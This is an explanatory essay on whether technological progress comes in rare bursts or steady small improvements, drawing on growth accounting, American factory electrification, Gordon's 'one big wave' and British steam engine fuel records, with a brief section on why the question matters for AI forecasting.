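# Does technological progress come in rare large bursts or steady small improvements? The evidence from growth history

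## What the question asks and how progress is measured

Economists and historians of technology have long disagreed about how new technology raises productivity, the amount that people can produce with given resources. One camp credits a few great breakthroughs, such as the steam engine and electric power. Another credits accumulated small improvements, most of them unknown outside the trade. A third holds that growth is steady for long periods, and that the events worth explaining are the rare ones that change its pace. The growth to be explained is large, since Hulten (2001), in *Total Factor Productivity*, puts American output per person at about $765 on the eve of the Revolution and $26,847 in 1997, both in 1992 dollars.

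Some of the disagreement is about what words mean. People who call progress "lumpy" may mean that it comes suddenly or that it comes from few sources, and they may be talking about the speed of a ship or the output of the whole world.

### Total factor productivity

The usual yardstick for technology's contribution to growth is total factor productivity (TFP), output per unit of combined labour and capital. Economists define it through a production function, an equation linking what an economy puts in to what it gets out:

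Y = A K^α L^(1−α)

Y is output, K is the stock of machines, buildings and other capital, L is labour, and A is TFP. The exponent α, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly output responds to capital. Crafts and Woltjer (2021), in *Growth accounting in economic history*, consider one third a good approximation for long-run work. With that value, 10% more capital raises output by about 3% if the workforce stays the same, and by 10% if the workforce also grows by 10%. A stands for technology in the sense that a 10% rise in A lets the same workers and capital produce 10% more.

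Dividing by L and taking growth rates turns the equation into an account:

growth of Y/L = α × growth of K/L + growth of A

So output per worker grows either because each worker has more capital or because A grows. Statisticians can measure output, capital and labour, and they can read α off capital's share of income if businesses pay for each input what it adds to output. They don't measure A directly, but calculate its growth by subtracting the contributions of capital and labour from output growth. A is therefore also called the Solow residual, after the economist Robert Solow, who derived it in 1957. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total factor productivity, 2025* (2026) shows that the output of private American businesses outside farming grew 2.6% in 2025. Capital input grew 2.7% and labour input 1.1%, for a weighted total of 1.7%. That leaves 0.8% for TFP, with the difference due to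 rounding.

A residual contains everything that the other terms leave out. Hulten repeats an old description of it as a "measure of our ignorance" and divides it into a wanted part, technical and organisational innovation, and an unwanted part that includes measurement error and missing inputs. Crafts and Woltjer add gains from stronger competition, larger markets and a better allocation of workers and capital. Yearly changes in the residual do not resemble a record of inventions. In FRED's *Private Nonfarm Business Sector* data, American TFP rose 3.9% in 2021, fell 1.1% in 2022 and rose 1.6% in 2023. American firms did not lose technical knowledge in 2022, so only averages over many years are of much use as evidence about technology.

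A also misses technology that one would want it to include. Much new technology reaches workers inside new equipment, and growth accounting then counts it as capital. Crafts and Woltjer attribute 0.77 percentage points of yearly growth in American labour productivity between 1974 and 1995 to information and communications technology (ICT), of which 0.41 points came through extra capital per worker. Similarly, Hulten points out that A doesn't include the technical change that firms get from their research spending, as long as the researchers and their equipment are counted as inputs.

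Quality improvements are even harder to measure. Hulten cites William Nordhaus, whose history of lighting led him to conclude that official price and output data "miss the most important technological revolutions in economic history". An American advisory commission estimated in 1996 that missed quality improvements add 0.6 percentage points a year to the growth of the consumer price index, which makes real growth look slower than it is. This correction must have some limit, though. Hulten calculates that applying it to all prices back to 1774 would cut estimated colonial income from $765 a head to $202, which he finds dubiously small.

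These choices can create or erase a burst, meaning a large gain concentrated in a short time compared with the trend before it. Charles Feinstein's 1981 estimates showed British TFP growth rising from 0.32% a year in 1760–1800 to 1.45% in 1800–1830. Later researchers replaced a faulty price index and reduced the excessive weight that early output figures gave to cotton. In the newest estimates that Crafts and Woltjer report, growth rises only from 0.29% to 0.37%. Estimates for the United States have fallen too. Solow attributed seven eighths of the growth in American labour productivity between 1909 and 1949 to technical change. *The Sources of Growth in a Technologically Progressive Economy* (Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer, 2017) used better data on workers' education and put the share at 60% for 1899–1941.

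### Sudden gains and concentrated gains

Bursts concern when gains arrive, while concentration is the degree to which total gains are due to a few innovations. Gains can be highly concentrated even if they arrive slowly. Three hypothetical economies, Tinker, Leap and Spread, help show the difference. Each doubles its productivity from 100 to 200 in 35 years.

Tinker grows 2% every year, which compounds to a doubling in almost exactly 35 years. Its people make about 2,000 unrelated improvements a year, each worth about a thousandth of one percent. Leap's productivity stays at 100 for 34 years, then doubles in the 35th, when a new machine reaches every workshop at once. Spread's growth also comes entirely from one invention, which doubles the output of any workshop that adopts it, but workshops adopt it gradually. About 2% of them have it after one year, 22% after ten, 49% after twenty, 81%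 after thirty and all of them after 35. Spread's average productivity therefore grows 2% every year, as Tinker's does.

A statistician with only the TFP series could easily identify Leap but couldn't tell Tinker from Spread. The difference between those two is what would have happened without the biggest innovation. Tinker would still have reached nearly 200, while Spread would have stayed at 100. A smooth growth curve is therefore good evidence against bursts, but not against concentration. The spacing of the data also matters. With one observation every 35 years, all three economies would look identical, and estimates of ancient output are centuries apart.

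The nearest real case to Spread may be steam power in Britain. Steam is a standard example of a general purpose technology (GPT), one that many sectors use, that keeps improving and that prompts further inventions. James Watt patented his engine in 1769. According to Crafts (2003), *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, steam matched water as a source of power only in 1830, and its main effect on productivity came about 80 years after Watt. The abstract of the journal version, Crafts (2004), puts the peak at about a hundred years after. The gain was slow and modest, never exceeding about 0.3 percentage points of labour productivity growth a year in Crafts and Woltjer's figures.

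Growth accountants calculate such a figure by adding two terms. The first is the growth in capital per worker, counting only capital that embodies the technology, weighted by that capital's share of income. The second is TFP growth in the industry that supplies the technology, weighted by the industry's output relative to GDP. The sum leaves out spillovers, such as a better factory layout that a new power source makes possible, and Crafts and Woltjer know of no agreed method for measuring those. It also doesn't answer the question that separated Tinker from Spread, which is how much faster growth was because of the technology. Crafts warns that this is much harder to find out, since people would have invested differently without the technology.

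How concentrated growth looks also depends on what counts as one innovation. The coal needed for a given amount of steam power fell by a factor of about fifteen between the engines that preceded Watt's and the high-pressure engines of the early twentieth century, through a long series of better boilers and designs. Growth looks much more concentrated if all of that improvement is credited to "steam" than if each boiler is counted separately.

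Gains can also be sudden without being concentrated in a single invention. Crafts and Woltjer show that German TFP grew 0.95% a year from 1913 to 1950, 3.29% from 1950 to 1974 and 1.87% from 1974 to 1990. Growth sped up after 1950 as Germany rebuilt after the war, moved workers into more productive sectors and adopted techniques that already existed elsewhere.

| | Few innovations | Many innovations or other sources |
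|---|---|---|
| Sudden gains | Leap | Germany, 1950–1974 |
| Gradual gains | Spread; roughly, British steam power | Tinker |

How concentrated gains are depends on how unequal innovations are in size. In a heavy-tailed distribution, very large values are far more common than in a bell curve, and researchers express how extreme the inequality is with a number called the tail exponent. Newman's *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* contrasts people's heights with the populations of towns. The tallest man on record was 4.8 times as tall as the shortest, while the largest American city has at least 150,000 times as many people as the smallest town. Adding one very tall person to a crowd hardly changes its average height, but leaving New York out of a list of towns noticeably changes their total population, because town populations have a heavy tail and heights don't. If innovations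 vary in size as towns do, a handful may outweigh thousands of others. Even then, the largest may take decades to spread, as steam did.

### Levels of analysis

A natural way to measure progress in a single technology is to track its record performance over time. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the past for clues about AI, measures a jump in that record, or discontinuity, by how many years of progress at the earlier rate it equals. Suppose a record stands at 600 units and has been rising by two units a year, and five years later someone reaches 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the earlier rate but took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. Using this method, AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) finds that the first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, put message speed 2,085 years ahead of its trend.

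Jumps of that kind do occur, but whether progress counts as a jump depends on the metric and the trend it is compared with. Nuclear weapons brought about 7,000 years' worth of progress in energy released per weight of explosive, yet AI Impacts finds no clear jump in energy per dollar. The tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest ships shows eleven jumps of ten years or more against a linear or exponential trend, but none against a hyperbola, a curve that steepens faster than an exponential. Still, uneven progress seems to be common at this level. Yin and Wang (2026), in *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress*, tracked records in nine domains, from superconductors to Formula 1 racing, and found long standstills broken by clusters of new records in all of them.

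Many such records average out within a sector, and the sector's contribution to growth in the whole economy then depends on its weight. American electric utilities raised their TFP by 5.0% a year between 1899 and 1941. In Crafts and Woltjer's survey, they account for only 5% of national TFP growth, which was about 1.3% a year. This implies that the sector's weight was little more than 1%. TFP in British cotton textiles grew by only 1.9% a year in 1780–1860, but the industry supplied 26% of national TFP growth because it was large and the rest of the economy was improving so little.

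Across the whole American economy, average income has grown steadily over the past 150 years, at about 2% a year apart from upheavals such as the Depression. The economist Charles Jones, whom Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) quotes at length, lists electrification, the combustion engine, antibiotics, semiconductors and the internet among the innovations of that period. Steady growth does not necessarily mean that these inventions mattered little. In lecture slides, Jones suggests that the great ideas may be what kept growth from slowing. If so, the steady growth would be the result of several Spreads, one after another, and income data alone could not rule this out.

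"Steady" progress can mean growth by equal amounts or by equal percentages each year. Philippon (2022), in *Additive Growth*, argues that TFP rises by roughly equal amounts. On his reading, American TFP has gained about 0.0245 a year since 1947, from a starting value of 1. Its percentage growth rate therefore halved after some 40 years, which an economist who expects constant percentages would see as a slowdown, even though the yearly gain did not shrink.

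Over millennia, growth looks different again. The economist Robin Hanson's 2022 Overcoming Bias post, *What Will Be Fifth Meta-Innovation?*, divides the human past into what are often called growth modes, long periods in which world output grows at a roughly constant exponential rate. Output doubled about every 250,000 years among foragers, every 1,000 years among farmers and every 15 years under industry. Hanson says innovations within each mode are so numerous and mostly so small that the total looks smooth, while the changes from one mode to the next were few and enormous. He has to estimate output before the industrial era from population, so the early rates are rough, but they differ so much that the differences would remain even with considerable error.

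The answer helps AI forecasters decide what to prepare for. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *International AI safety report 2026* (2026), a summary of an international scientific review, says that by 2030 AI progress could slow or plateau, continue at its present rate or accelerate dramatically. A burst would leave little time to react, and AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* says that the value of planning for certain outcomes depends on how likely a jump is. Concentration matters for a separate worry, that whoever makes one decisive innovation could pull far ahead of everyone else. Past technologies offer a starting estimate for both, and for the length of takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. But forecasters have to distinguish progress in a technology from growth in the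 economy. Jones's *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) accepts that AI could speed up economic growth but expects "weak links", the tasks that machines do not yet do well, to delay that speed-up. Jones notes that a desktop computer now has 100 million times as many transistors as people had to work with in the 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times more productive.

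## The case that a few great inventions drive growth

Economists who credit growth to a few great inventions think real economies work much like Spread, except that a new invention starts to drive growth as the gains from the last one run out. Joseph Schumpeter wrote the classic version of this idea in the first half of the twentieth century. He thought innovation differs in kind from adding more of what already exists, and gave the example that adding mail coaches never produces a railway.

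Schumpeter also argued that innovations arrive in clusters. The first entrepreneur in a new field has to win over bankers, train workers and change customers' habits. Each success makes the next attempt easier, so many imitators soon follow. Their investment produces a boom, which ends when the new goods reach the market and older firms start to fail. In *Business Cycles* (1939), Schumpeter described three long waves: cotton, iron and steam from the 1780s, railways from the 1840s, and electricity, chemicals and motor cars from the 1890s. On this account, growth would come in waves even if inventions arrived at a steady pace, because entrepreneurs adopt them in clusters.

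### Macroinventions and the limits of refinement

Joel Mokyr, an economic historian at Northwestern University, divided inventions into two kinds in *The Lever of Riches* (1990). Macroinventions are radical new techniques without clear precedent, and microinventions are the small later steps that improve them, adapt them and make them cheaper. Firms look for microinventions where they expect savings, so prices and costs explain microinventions fairly well. According to *What makes Joel Mokyr great* in Works in Progress, nobody could have predicted macroinventions from prices and costs, because they depended on advances in people's understanding of the world.

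Mokyr accepted that microinventions are far more numerous and account for most gains in productivity. But he argued that macroinventions are still needed because refinement has diminishing returns. Engineers tend to make the largest and easiest improvements to a technique first, and they eventually run out of worthwhile improvements unless a new macroinvention gives them something else to work on.

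But great inventions do not seem to have been enough for growth. The Nobel Prize's *From stagnation to sustained growth* (2025), a popular essay on the economics prize that Mokyr shared that year, shows that income per person in Britain and Sweden barely grew between 1300 and 1700, despite heavy ploughs, windmills and the printing press. Mokyr's explanation is that people at the time had instructions for making things work (prescriptive knowledge) but little understanding of why they worked (propositional knowledge). They therefore could not easily tell a promising idea from a hopeless one, and wasted effort on alchemy and perpetual motion machines.

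From the Scientific Revolution onwards, people increasingly used scientific knowledge to extend practical knowledge, and vice versa. Engineers improved the steam engine using new findings about atmospheric pressure and vacuums, and steelmakers benefited from learning how oxygen removes carbon from molten iron. Britain also had many artisans who could turn a design into a working product, and its Parliament made it harder for privileged groups to block change.

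In its present form, Mokyr's argument gives single inventions a smaller role than the word "macroinvention" suggests. In *Sustained economic growth through technological progress*, a summary of the prize committee's longer scientific background, Malfetano (2025) writes that the Industrial Revolution differed from earlier breakthroughs in its effect on the long-term growth rate, and that several other societies had been technologically ahead of England much earlier. The change in the eighteenth century was that people could develop an invention further once they had it, and much of that development consists of microinventions.

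Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who shared the other half of the prize, offer the great-inventions view even less support. In their 1992 model, firms keep displacing one another with better products, none of which has to be a great invention, and the long series of replacements produces steady growth. Conversable Economist's *A Nobel for the Economics of Technology* (2025) adds that the committee overstates how far the laureates have explained innovation-driven growth.

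### How a general purpose technology spreads

In 1995 the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg explained how one invention could raise productivity across a whole economy. Their theory concerns general purpose technologies (GPTs), which many industries can use, such as the electric motor. Because the market is large, motor makers have good reason to keep improving the motor and cutting its price. Each improvement gives people in other industries more reason to invent things that rely on motors. Those inventions enlarge the market for motors, which encourages the makers to improve motors further.

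The middle step, which Bresnahan and Trajtenberg call "innovational complementarities", is the crucial one. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) quotes their explanation that research in the industries that use a GPT becomes more productive when the GPT improves. Suppose a new factory layout costs $100,000 to design and would save only $60,000 in a plant full of steam-driven shafts. Nobody would design it until cheap motors raised the saving to, say, $300,000. The economy would then gain from both the motor and the new layout.

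The loop can also stall, because motor makers do not collect the savings from better factory layouts and factory designers do not collect the profits on extra motor sales. Each side therefore invests less than would be best for both, and may wait for the other to move first.

The number of GPTs is less clear. A list by Richard Lipsey, Clifford Bekar and Kenneth Carlaw includes the waterwheel, steam, electricity, internal combustion, railways, motor vehicles, lasers and the internet, as well as ways of organising work such as the factory system and mass production. David and Wright worry that history may be too short for so many separate revolutions, and suggest treating some of them as branches of deeper breakthroughs. This grouping keeps the number of great inventions small, much as counting improved boilers as part of steam power does.

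### The electrification of American factories

GPT theorists' most common example is electric power in factories, which historians have documented unusually well. In a typical nineteenth-century factory, a single steam engine or water wheel drove all the machines. It turned iron or steel shafts that hung from the ceiling along the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion to shorter shafts and then to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. The whole system ran all day, even when few machines were in use, and one breakdown could stop the factory.

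*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine 1983) traces how American manufacturers replaced this system. They probably first drove machinery with electricity in 1883. For about a decade, most of them put a motor where the steam engine had been and kept the shafts and belts. At a Connecticut textile mill in 1895, one motor drove 1,200 looms.

During the 1890s some firms moved to "group drive", in which each motor turned a short shaft for one group of machines. This let departments start and stop independently. General Electric's plant at Schenectady had 43 motors turning about a mile of shafting. The last step was "unit drive", which gave every machine its own motor and eliminated the shafts. A few manufacturers used it before 1900, but it became the usual arrangement only in the 1920s.

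The table gives Devine's figures for the spread of electric motors and for productivity in American manufacturing. Both productivity columns are indexes that start from 100 in 1879.

| Year | Electric motors' share of capacity for driving machinery | Output per hour of labour | Output per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | 53% | 187 | 49 |
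| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

By 1919 electric motors supplied over half the power capacity in manufacturing, yet output per hour had grown slowly and output per unit of capital had been falling for 40 years. Over the next ten years manufacturing output rose 64% while hours worked fell 5%.

Cheaper power cannot explain a jump of that size. Fuel or purchased electricity usually made up between 0.5% and 3% of the cost of a product, and group drive typically cut coal use by 20–25%. Even at the top of both ranges, the saving was less than 1% of total cost. Manufacturers reported much larger gains from the changes they could make once the shafts were gone. In 1901 the engineer F. B. Crocker summarised reports that output often rose by 20–30% or more with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. Satisfied firms may have been more likely to report, so the typical gain was perhaps smaller,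 but even a much smaller gain would exceed the fuel saving.

Most of these gains came from redesigning the factory. Managers could place machines in the order the work passed through them, which reduced carrying. Overhead cranes could travel where belts had been in the way. Buildings no longer had to support heavy shafting, so firms could build them lighter and on one storey. Firms could also add a wing without rehanging the shafts. The historian E. B. Kapstein considers this the main reason Scovill, a Connecticut brass manufacturer, switched to unit drive.

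The need for redesign also caused the long delay. Many firms owned steam-powered plants that still worked, and scrapping them early was unprofitable. Toolmakers had always built machine tools with pulleys for belts, and as late as 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30% of their range to individual motors. Unit drive also needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive, because each motor had to handle its own machine's peak load.

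Electricity was scarce at first. In 1909 manufacturers generated on site the current for 64% of their motor capacity, which many small firms could not afford to do. Steam turbines and larger networks then made central power stations much cheaper to run. David and Wright find that electrification sped up only after 1914–1917, when the utilities' rates fell substantially in real terms. In the 1920s conditions for investment were good, and firms built new plants around unit drive.

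In David and Wright's figures, total factor productivity in manufacturing grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of 14 industry groups, and the exception, transport equipment, had already surged in the decade before. The economist Arnold Harberger distinguishes growth that resembles yeast, rising everywhere from a common cause, from growth that resembles mushrooms, appearing in scattered places for unrelated reasons. David and Wright find that growth in the 1920s resembled yeast, unlike the mushroom-like growth Harberger found in the American economy of the 1970s and 1980s. Industries that electrified more also raised their output per unit of capital more. The breadth of the speedup is better evidence for a general-purpose technology than its timing, because many unrelated improvements would be unlikely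 to speed up in nearly every industry at once.

### Gordon's "one big wave"

The economist Robert Gordon extends the argument from one technology to a century of American growth. He attributes the fast growth of the mid-twentieth century to a few clusters of "great inventions", chiefly electricity, the internal combustion engine, chemicals and pharmaceuticals, and modern communications. Bakker and colleagues report his 2016 estimates that TFP grew 0.46% a year from 1890 to 1920, 1.89% from 1920 to 1970 and 0.64% from 1970 to 2014. Over fifty years, productivity would grow about 2.5-fold at the 1920–1970 rate but less than 1.4-fold at the 1970–2014 rate.

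Gordon calls this "one big wave" and doubts that another like it is coming. He argues that many of the gains could happen only once, such as those from replacing a city's horses with motor vehicles. Mokyr (2025) agrees that great inventions matter, but in his Nobel lecture he disputed the idea that inventors have already picked the low-hanging fruit. He said that science keeps building taller ladders and that the best fruit may be near the top of the tree, although he conceded that a lot could go wrong.

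If Gordon is right about the past, a few technologies should account for most TFP growth over long periods. Productivity should also rise in waves some decades after each general-purpose technology appears, and growth should fade when no new great invention is available, however hard engineers work on the old ones. On the first prediction, Bakker and colleagues attribute just under 40% of TFP growth in 1899–1941 to Gordon's great inventions, which is a large share for a few technologies but less than half.

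Waves of growth are hard to test for because the lag between an invention and its effect on productivity can be almost any length. Growth was slow between 1970 and 2014 even though computers, the most obvious general-purpose technology since electricity, were spreading. Gordon can reply that computers affected a narrower part of life than electricity did. David and Wright argued in 1999 that the computer was still young. In 1979 computers provided only 0.56% of the services that American businesses got from their equipment, and David and Wright compared their spread by the late 1980s to that of factory electrification around 1900. They also warned that a surge would not necessarily follow. Slow growth may mean that a great invention is missing or that one is still maturing, and someone who allows both explanations can fit nearly any productivity series.

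The British watch industry offers some direct evidence on whether refinement runs out without macroinventions. Mokyr's own *Bottom up or top down* (2018) cites research by Morgan Kelly and Cormac Ó Gráda finding that the industry's productivity rose continuously in the eighteenth century without a macroinvention. Mokyr could say that the watchmakers were still benefiting from an earlier breakthrough, the balance spring, which had transformed the watch in the 1670s. Even so, the returns to refinement held up for a long time, and "eventually" is too vague for a forecaster to work out when they should fail.

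### Leaps and recombination

Gordon and the GPT theorists say little about inventors as people. Diamond (2026), in *Entrepreneurs Make Leaps*, puts them at the centre. Arthur Diamond, an economist at the University of Nebraska Omaha, is responding to the "theory of the adjacent possible", in which new technologies come from combining existing ones. Roger Koppl, Stuart Kauffman and their colleagues express it as an equation:

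M_t = M_(t−1) + P × Σ α_i × C(M_(t−1), i)

M is the number of distinct goods in the economy, and C(M, i) is the number of ways to choose i of them. The share of those combinations that are plausible is α_i, and P is the chance that a plausible combination produces a valuable new good. Koppl and colleagues set P at 0.0006 and allow combinations of up to four goods. With their values, an economy with 10 goods gains a new one about every 1,250 periods, while an economy with 100 goods gains more than four every period. The number of goods therefore stagnates for a very long time and then explodes, without any need for remarkable people. Koppl and colleagues conclude that the Industrial Revolution was inevitable.

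Diamond objects that the equation's values were chosen to reproduce the historical curve, so the good fit proves little. The limit of four components rules out even a pencil, which has at least five. More importantly, holding P and α_i fixed assumes that inventors' persistence, property rights and regulation make no difference, though one would expect them to change the odds of success. Diamond counters the equation with stories about people such as Wilbur Wright, George Stephenson, Josiah Wedgwood and Steve Jobs. He argues that some of them pursued things well outside the adjacent possible, and that progress would have been slower without their courage and perseverance.

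Diamond's criticism of the equation is stronger than his case for leaps. Stories about people who succeeded leave out those who were just as bold and failed, and they can't show how long the world would have waited for someone else. One of his examples, the iPhone, combined a phone, a music player and a camera in one device, which looks much like recombination. Inventors could also matter a great deal in an economy where no single invention does, since P could rise with effort and good laws even if every new good were a small step from the last.

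### Being necessary and being responsible

Much of the case for great inventions rests on the argument that later improvements could not have happened without them. Without electric motors there would have been no unit drive (a separate motor for each machine), and without unit drive American firms could not have redesigned their factories as they did. This is probably true, but it doesn't follow that the motor was responsible for all the gains.

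In a hypothetical factory, motors alone save 1% of costs, a new layout alone saves nothing because the shafts are in the way, and the two together save 25%. Removing the motors would lose all 25 points of savings, and removing the layout would lose 24. If each invention got credit for everything that depended on it, the credit would total 49 points, though the factory saved only 25. In the real case, the savings also depended on other advances, including the steam turbine, cheap utility power and machine tools that engineers had redesigned for motors. Any division of the credit among them is partly a convention.

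Crediting an invention with everything that needed it also has no natural stopping point. If the motor gets credit for everything that needed it, then copper wire and the discovery of electromagnetic induction deserve equal credit for everything that needed the motor. As with Tinker and Spread, it is more useful to ask how much people would have lost without the invention. That depends on the alternatives and on how soon someone else would have invented it. Nikola Tesla and Galileo Ferraris independently developed the alternating current induction motor within a few years of each other, so without Tesla the world might have waited only briefly for it. The loss could still be large for an invention that nobody else was close to, but we can't infer from an invention's importance to later technology whether anyone else was close.

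Comparing Britain with the United States gives a rough check on how much electrification did by itself. By the end of the 1930s, British manufacturers had electrified about as fully as American ones. David and Wright report that British manufacturing TFP growth rose from 0.6% a year before 1914 to 1.9% in 1924–1937. On the most comparable figures, American growth rose from 0.7% in 1889–1909 to 5.3% in 1919–1929, then fell to about 2% in 1929–1937. The British acceleration supports the idea that electrification had wide effects, but the American surge was far larger.

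David and Wright think technology alone doesn't fully explain the American surge. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and after 1920 the real hourly wage of industrial workers was 50–70% higher than a decade earlier. Employers hired more selectively, kept workers longer, and could choose from a growing number of high school graduates, who learned new routines easily. The American acceleration of 4.6 points therefore almost certainly overstates what electrification could do. Britain's 1.3-point acceleration may understate it, because British apprenticeships were declining in the same years without much to replace them, and the country was also suffering from lost export markets and an overvalued pound.

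## The case that small improvements add up to most progress

Mokyr accepts that microinventions account for most gains in productivity. Other scholars doubt that great inventions stand out much from the small ones around them. S. C. Gilfillan, an American sociologist who traced the history of the ship, argued in *The Sociology of Invention* (1935) that an "important invention" is an accumulation of small details with no definite beginning or end. The economic historian Nathan Rosenberg stressed that new technologies start out crude and that makers and users keep improving them as they spread. Devendra Sahal, in *Patterns of Technological Innovation* (1981), treated progress as slow learning from building and running machines.

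Robin Hanson adds on Overcoming Bias that innovations are largely independent of one another, so even the rare large ones change the total only slightly. He is therefore sceptical of forecasts that depend on one very large innovation in a future technology.

### Poor first versions

Rick Korzekwa of AI Impacts studied how major technologies arrive and found that the first version almost always has very little practical value. The first steamship to cross the Atlantic was slower than a fast sailing ship. The first aeroplane to cross it took the shortest reasonable route and crash-landed in Ireland. The first apparatus for purifying penicillin did not make enough of the drug to save the first patient. Even the 1858 telegraph cable, which was far ahead of the trend in message speed, took a whole day to send a few hundred characters and failed after three weeks.

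Korzekwa's explanation is that inventors reach a milestone soonest by improving the one thing it requires and sacrificing the rest. For example, to get a First World War bomber across an ocean, they needed range and could give up the bombs. The clearest exception he knows of is the atomic bomb, whose designers solved many practical problems before the first test because they had to produce a usable weapon quickly from very scarce material.

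Technologies often improve quickly after their first version. The average speed of crossing the Atlantic doubled over roughly 300 years of sail, doubled again over about 50 years of steam, and doubled twice more in less than 40 years of flight. The brightest artificial light doubled in intensity about every ten years between 1800 and 1945, and every six months for more than 15 years after the laser was invented in 1960.

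Korzekwa offers these patterns as impressions and thinks there is about a 50% chance that at least one is mostly wrong. Most of his examples came from a crowdsourced list of suspected jumps, and AI Impacts favoured those with clear measures of progress. The list covers technologies that became famous, so it leaves out any that started badly and stayed bad. That probably makes fast improvement look more reliable than it is. The pattern that first versions were weak is harder to dismiss, because people nominated these inventions for being unusually dramatic.

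New technologies do not always improve quickly at first. *British engineering skills in the age of steam* (Kitsikopoulos, 2017) compared 111 records of fuel use in working steam engines with the ideal rates calculated by two experts of the time. In the first 25 years after each of the Newcomen and Watt engines appeared, working engines did not get consistently closer to the ideal rates, but they did afterwards as engineers learned from experience.

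### Coal and the steam engine

Steam engines are a good test of how much small improvements add, because engineers recorded how much coal their engines burned. Thomas Newcomen installed his first commercial engine in 1712. It filled a cylinder with steam, then condensed the steam with a spurt of cold water so that atmospheric pressure pushed the piston down. Each stroke wasted heat, because the next steam had to warm the cylinder again. Only coal mines had much use for an engine that burned so much coal, because they could fuel it with pieces too broken to sell.

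Merchants and Mechanics' *The Steam Engine* (2018), which summarizes work by the economic historian Robert Allen, gives the following figures for the coal needed to deliver one horsepower for one hour.

| Engine | Pounds of coal per horsepower-hour | Cut from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Early Newcomen engines | 45 | |
| Newcomen engines after many small changes by their operators | 30 | 33% |
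| John Smeaton's version, 1772 | 17.6 | 41% |
| James Watt's engine with a separate condenser, 1776 | 8.8 | 50% |
| Improved engines, mid-1830s | 3.5 | 60% |

*The Making of Steam Power Technology* (Nuvolari, 2004) describes how Smeaton built an experimental steam engine at his house and varied one component at a time until he found the best proportions. These adjustments cut fuel use by nearly as large a percentage as Watt's condenser did, even though Smeaton didn't invent a new kind of engine.

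Over the whole period coal use fell by a factor of nearly 13. The condenser contributed a factor of 2, and everything else a factor of about 6.4. Because successive cuts multiply, it is natural to divide the credit by logarithms, which gives the condenser 27% of the improvement. But the last row includes Richard Trevithick's use of high-pressure steam, which one could also call a great invention. If Trevithick gets credit for the whole fall after 1776, the small improvements made before Watt still account for 37%. Refinement therefore accounts for between 37% and 73% of the fuel saving, depending on how one classifies the later engines.

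The condenser also shows that refinement can reach a limit. Watt first tried modest changes, such as a wooden cylinder and a carefully measured jet of cold water. He found that a hot cylinder saved fuel but spoiled the vacuum, while a cold one gave more power but wasted fuel. Nuvolari concludes that no adjustment to Newcomen's design could have avoided this trade-off. Watt avoided it in 1765 by condensing the steam in a second vessel, so that the cylinder could stay hot. The first full-scale engines still took until 1776 to build, and they needed more accurate cylinders and valves than Newcomen's. The ironmaster John Wilkinson's new method of boring cylinders, developed in 1774, helped a good deal.

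Engines that burned less coal could also be used profitably in more places. In *The British Industrial Revolution in Global Perspective*, Allen (2010) argues that the famous machines of the eighteenth century were at first barely profitable in Britain, where wages were high and coal was cheap, and unprofitable elsewhere. Britain had more than 20,000 spinning jennies (hand-powered machines that spun several threads at once) in 1787, while France had only 900 in 1790. British engineers then spent decades reducing the labour, capital and fuel that each machine needed, until the machines were profitable in low-wage countries too. By 1847, the best pumping engines burned about 3 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour, and the price of coal hardly affected whether an engine was profitable. Most of the world therefore got little from the original inventions until other people had improved them.

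Allen disagrees with Mokyr about the original inventions as well. He thinks the ideas behind them were often banal, and that high wages and cheap coal explain why British inventors worked hard to make them function.

Small improvements may matter just as much to how widely a modern machine spreads. The shuttleless loom was a breakthrough that was on sale by the 1970s, but mills could not yet use it throughout the textile industry (Baily 1985).

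### Shared engine reports in Cornwall

Much of the later saving in coal came from the copper and tin mines of Cornwall, which had to import their coal from Wales by sea. Watt and his partner Matthew Boulton sold engines there from 1777 and charged the mines a third of what they saved on fuel compared with a Newcomen engine. Watt's patent, which Parliament had extended to 1800, covered any engine with a separate condenser and any engine driven by steam instead of atmospheric pressure. *Collective Invention during the British Industrial Revolution* (Nuvolari, 2001) describes how Boulton and Watt refused to license it to local engineers, including Jonathan Hornblower, who in 1781 developed an engine that used the same steam in two cylinders in turn.

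After the patent expired, the mine owners' bills fell, but they neglected their engines. In 1811 a group of mine managers started a monthly journal, *Lean's Engine Reporter*, which published each engine's design, operating procedures and "duty". Duty was the number of pounds of water an engine could raise by one foot with one bushel of coal. At about the same time, Trevithick built a high-pressure pumping engine in Cornwall and left others free to copy it. The engineer William Pole wrote in 1844 that average duty had risen from 28 million to over 50 million since 1821, and that of the best engines from 47 million to over 100 million. By the usual conversion, the average engine's coal use fell from about 6 pounds per horsepower-hour to less than 3.5. The changes had been so gradual that Pole found it hard to tell when or how each had been made, or who had made it.

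Allen calls this arrangement collective invention. Rival firms freely share the design and performance of their equipment, and each builds on what the others have learned. He first described it among the ironmasters of Cleveland in northern England, who made their blast furnaces taller and hotter step by step between 1850 and 1875.

Nuvolari explains why sharing suited Cornwall. No theory of the time could predict how well a new engine would work, so engineers made small changes to designs that had already done well, and having more examples helped them guess better. Investors often held shares in several mines, so they gained when the whole district improved. The mines hired engineers separately for each engine, so a good result in the *Reporter* advertised an engineer's work. Cornish engineers also largely stopped patenting. In *Data for engineering design*, Nuvolari calculates that Cornwall's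 share of British steam patents fell from 9.38% in the years up to 1812 to 0.89% in 1813–1852, while its engineers led the field. Some outsiders did not believe the Cornish results, and in 1838 G. H. Palmer argued that the reported duties were physically impossible.

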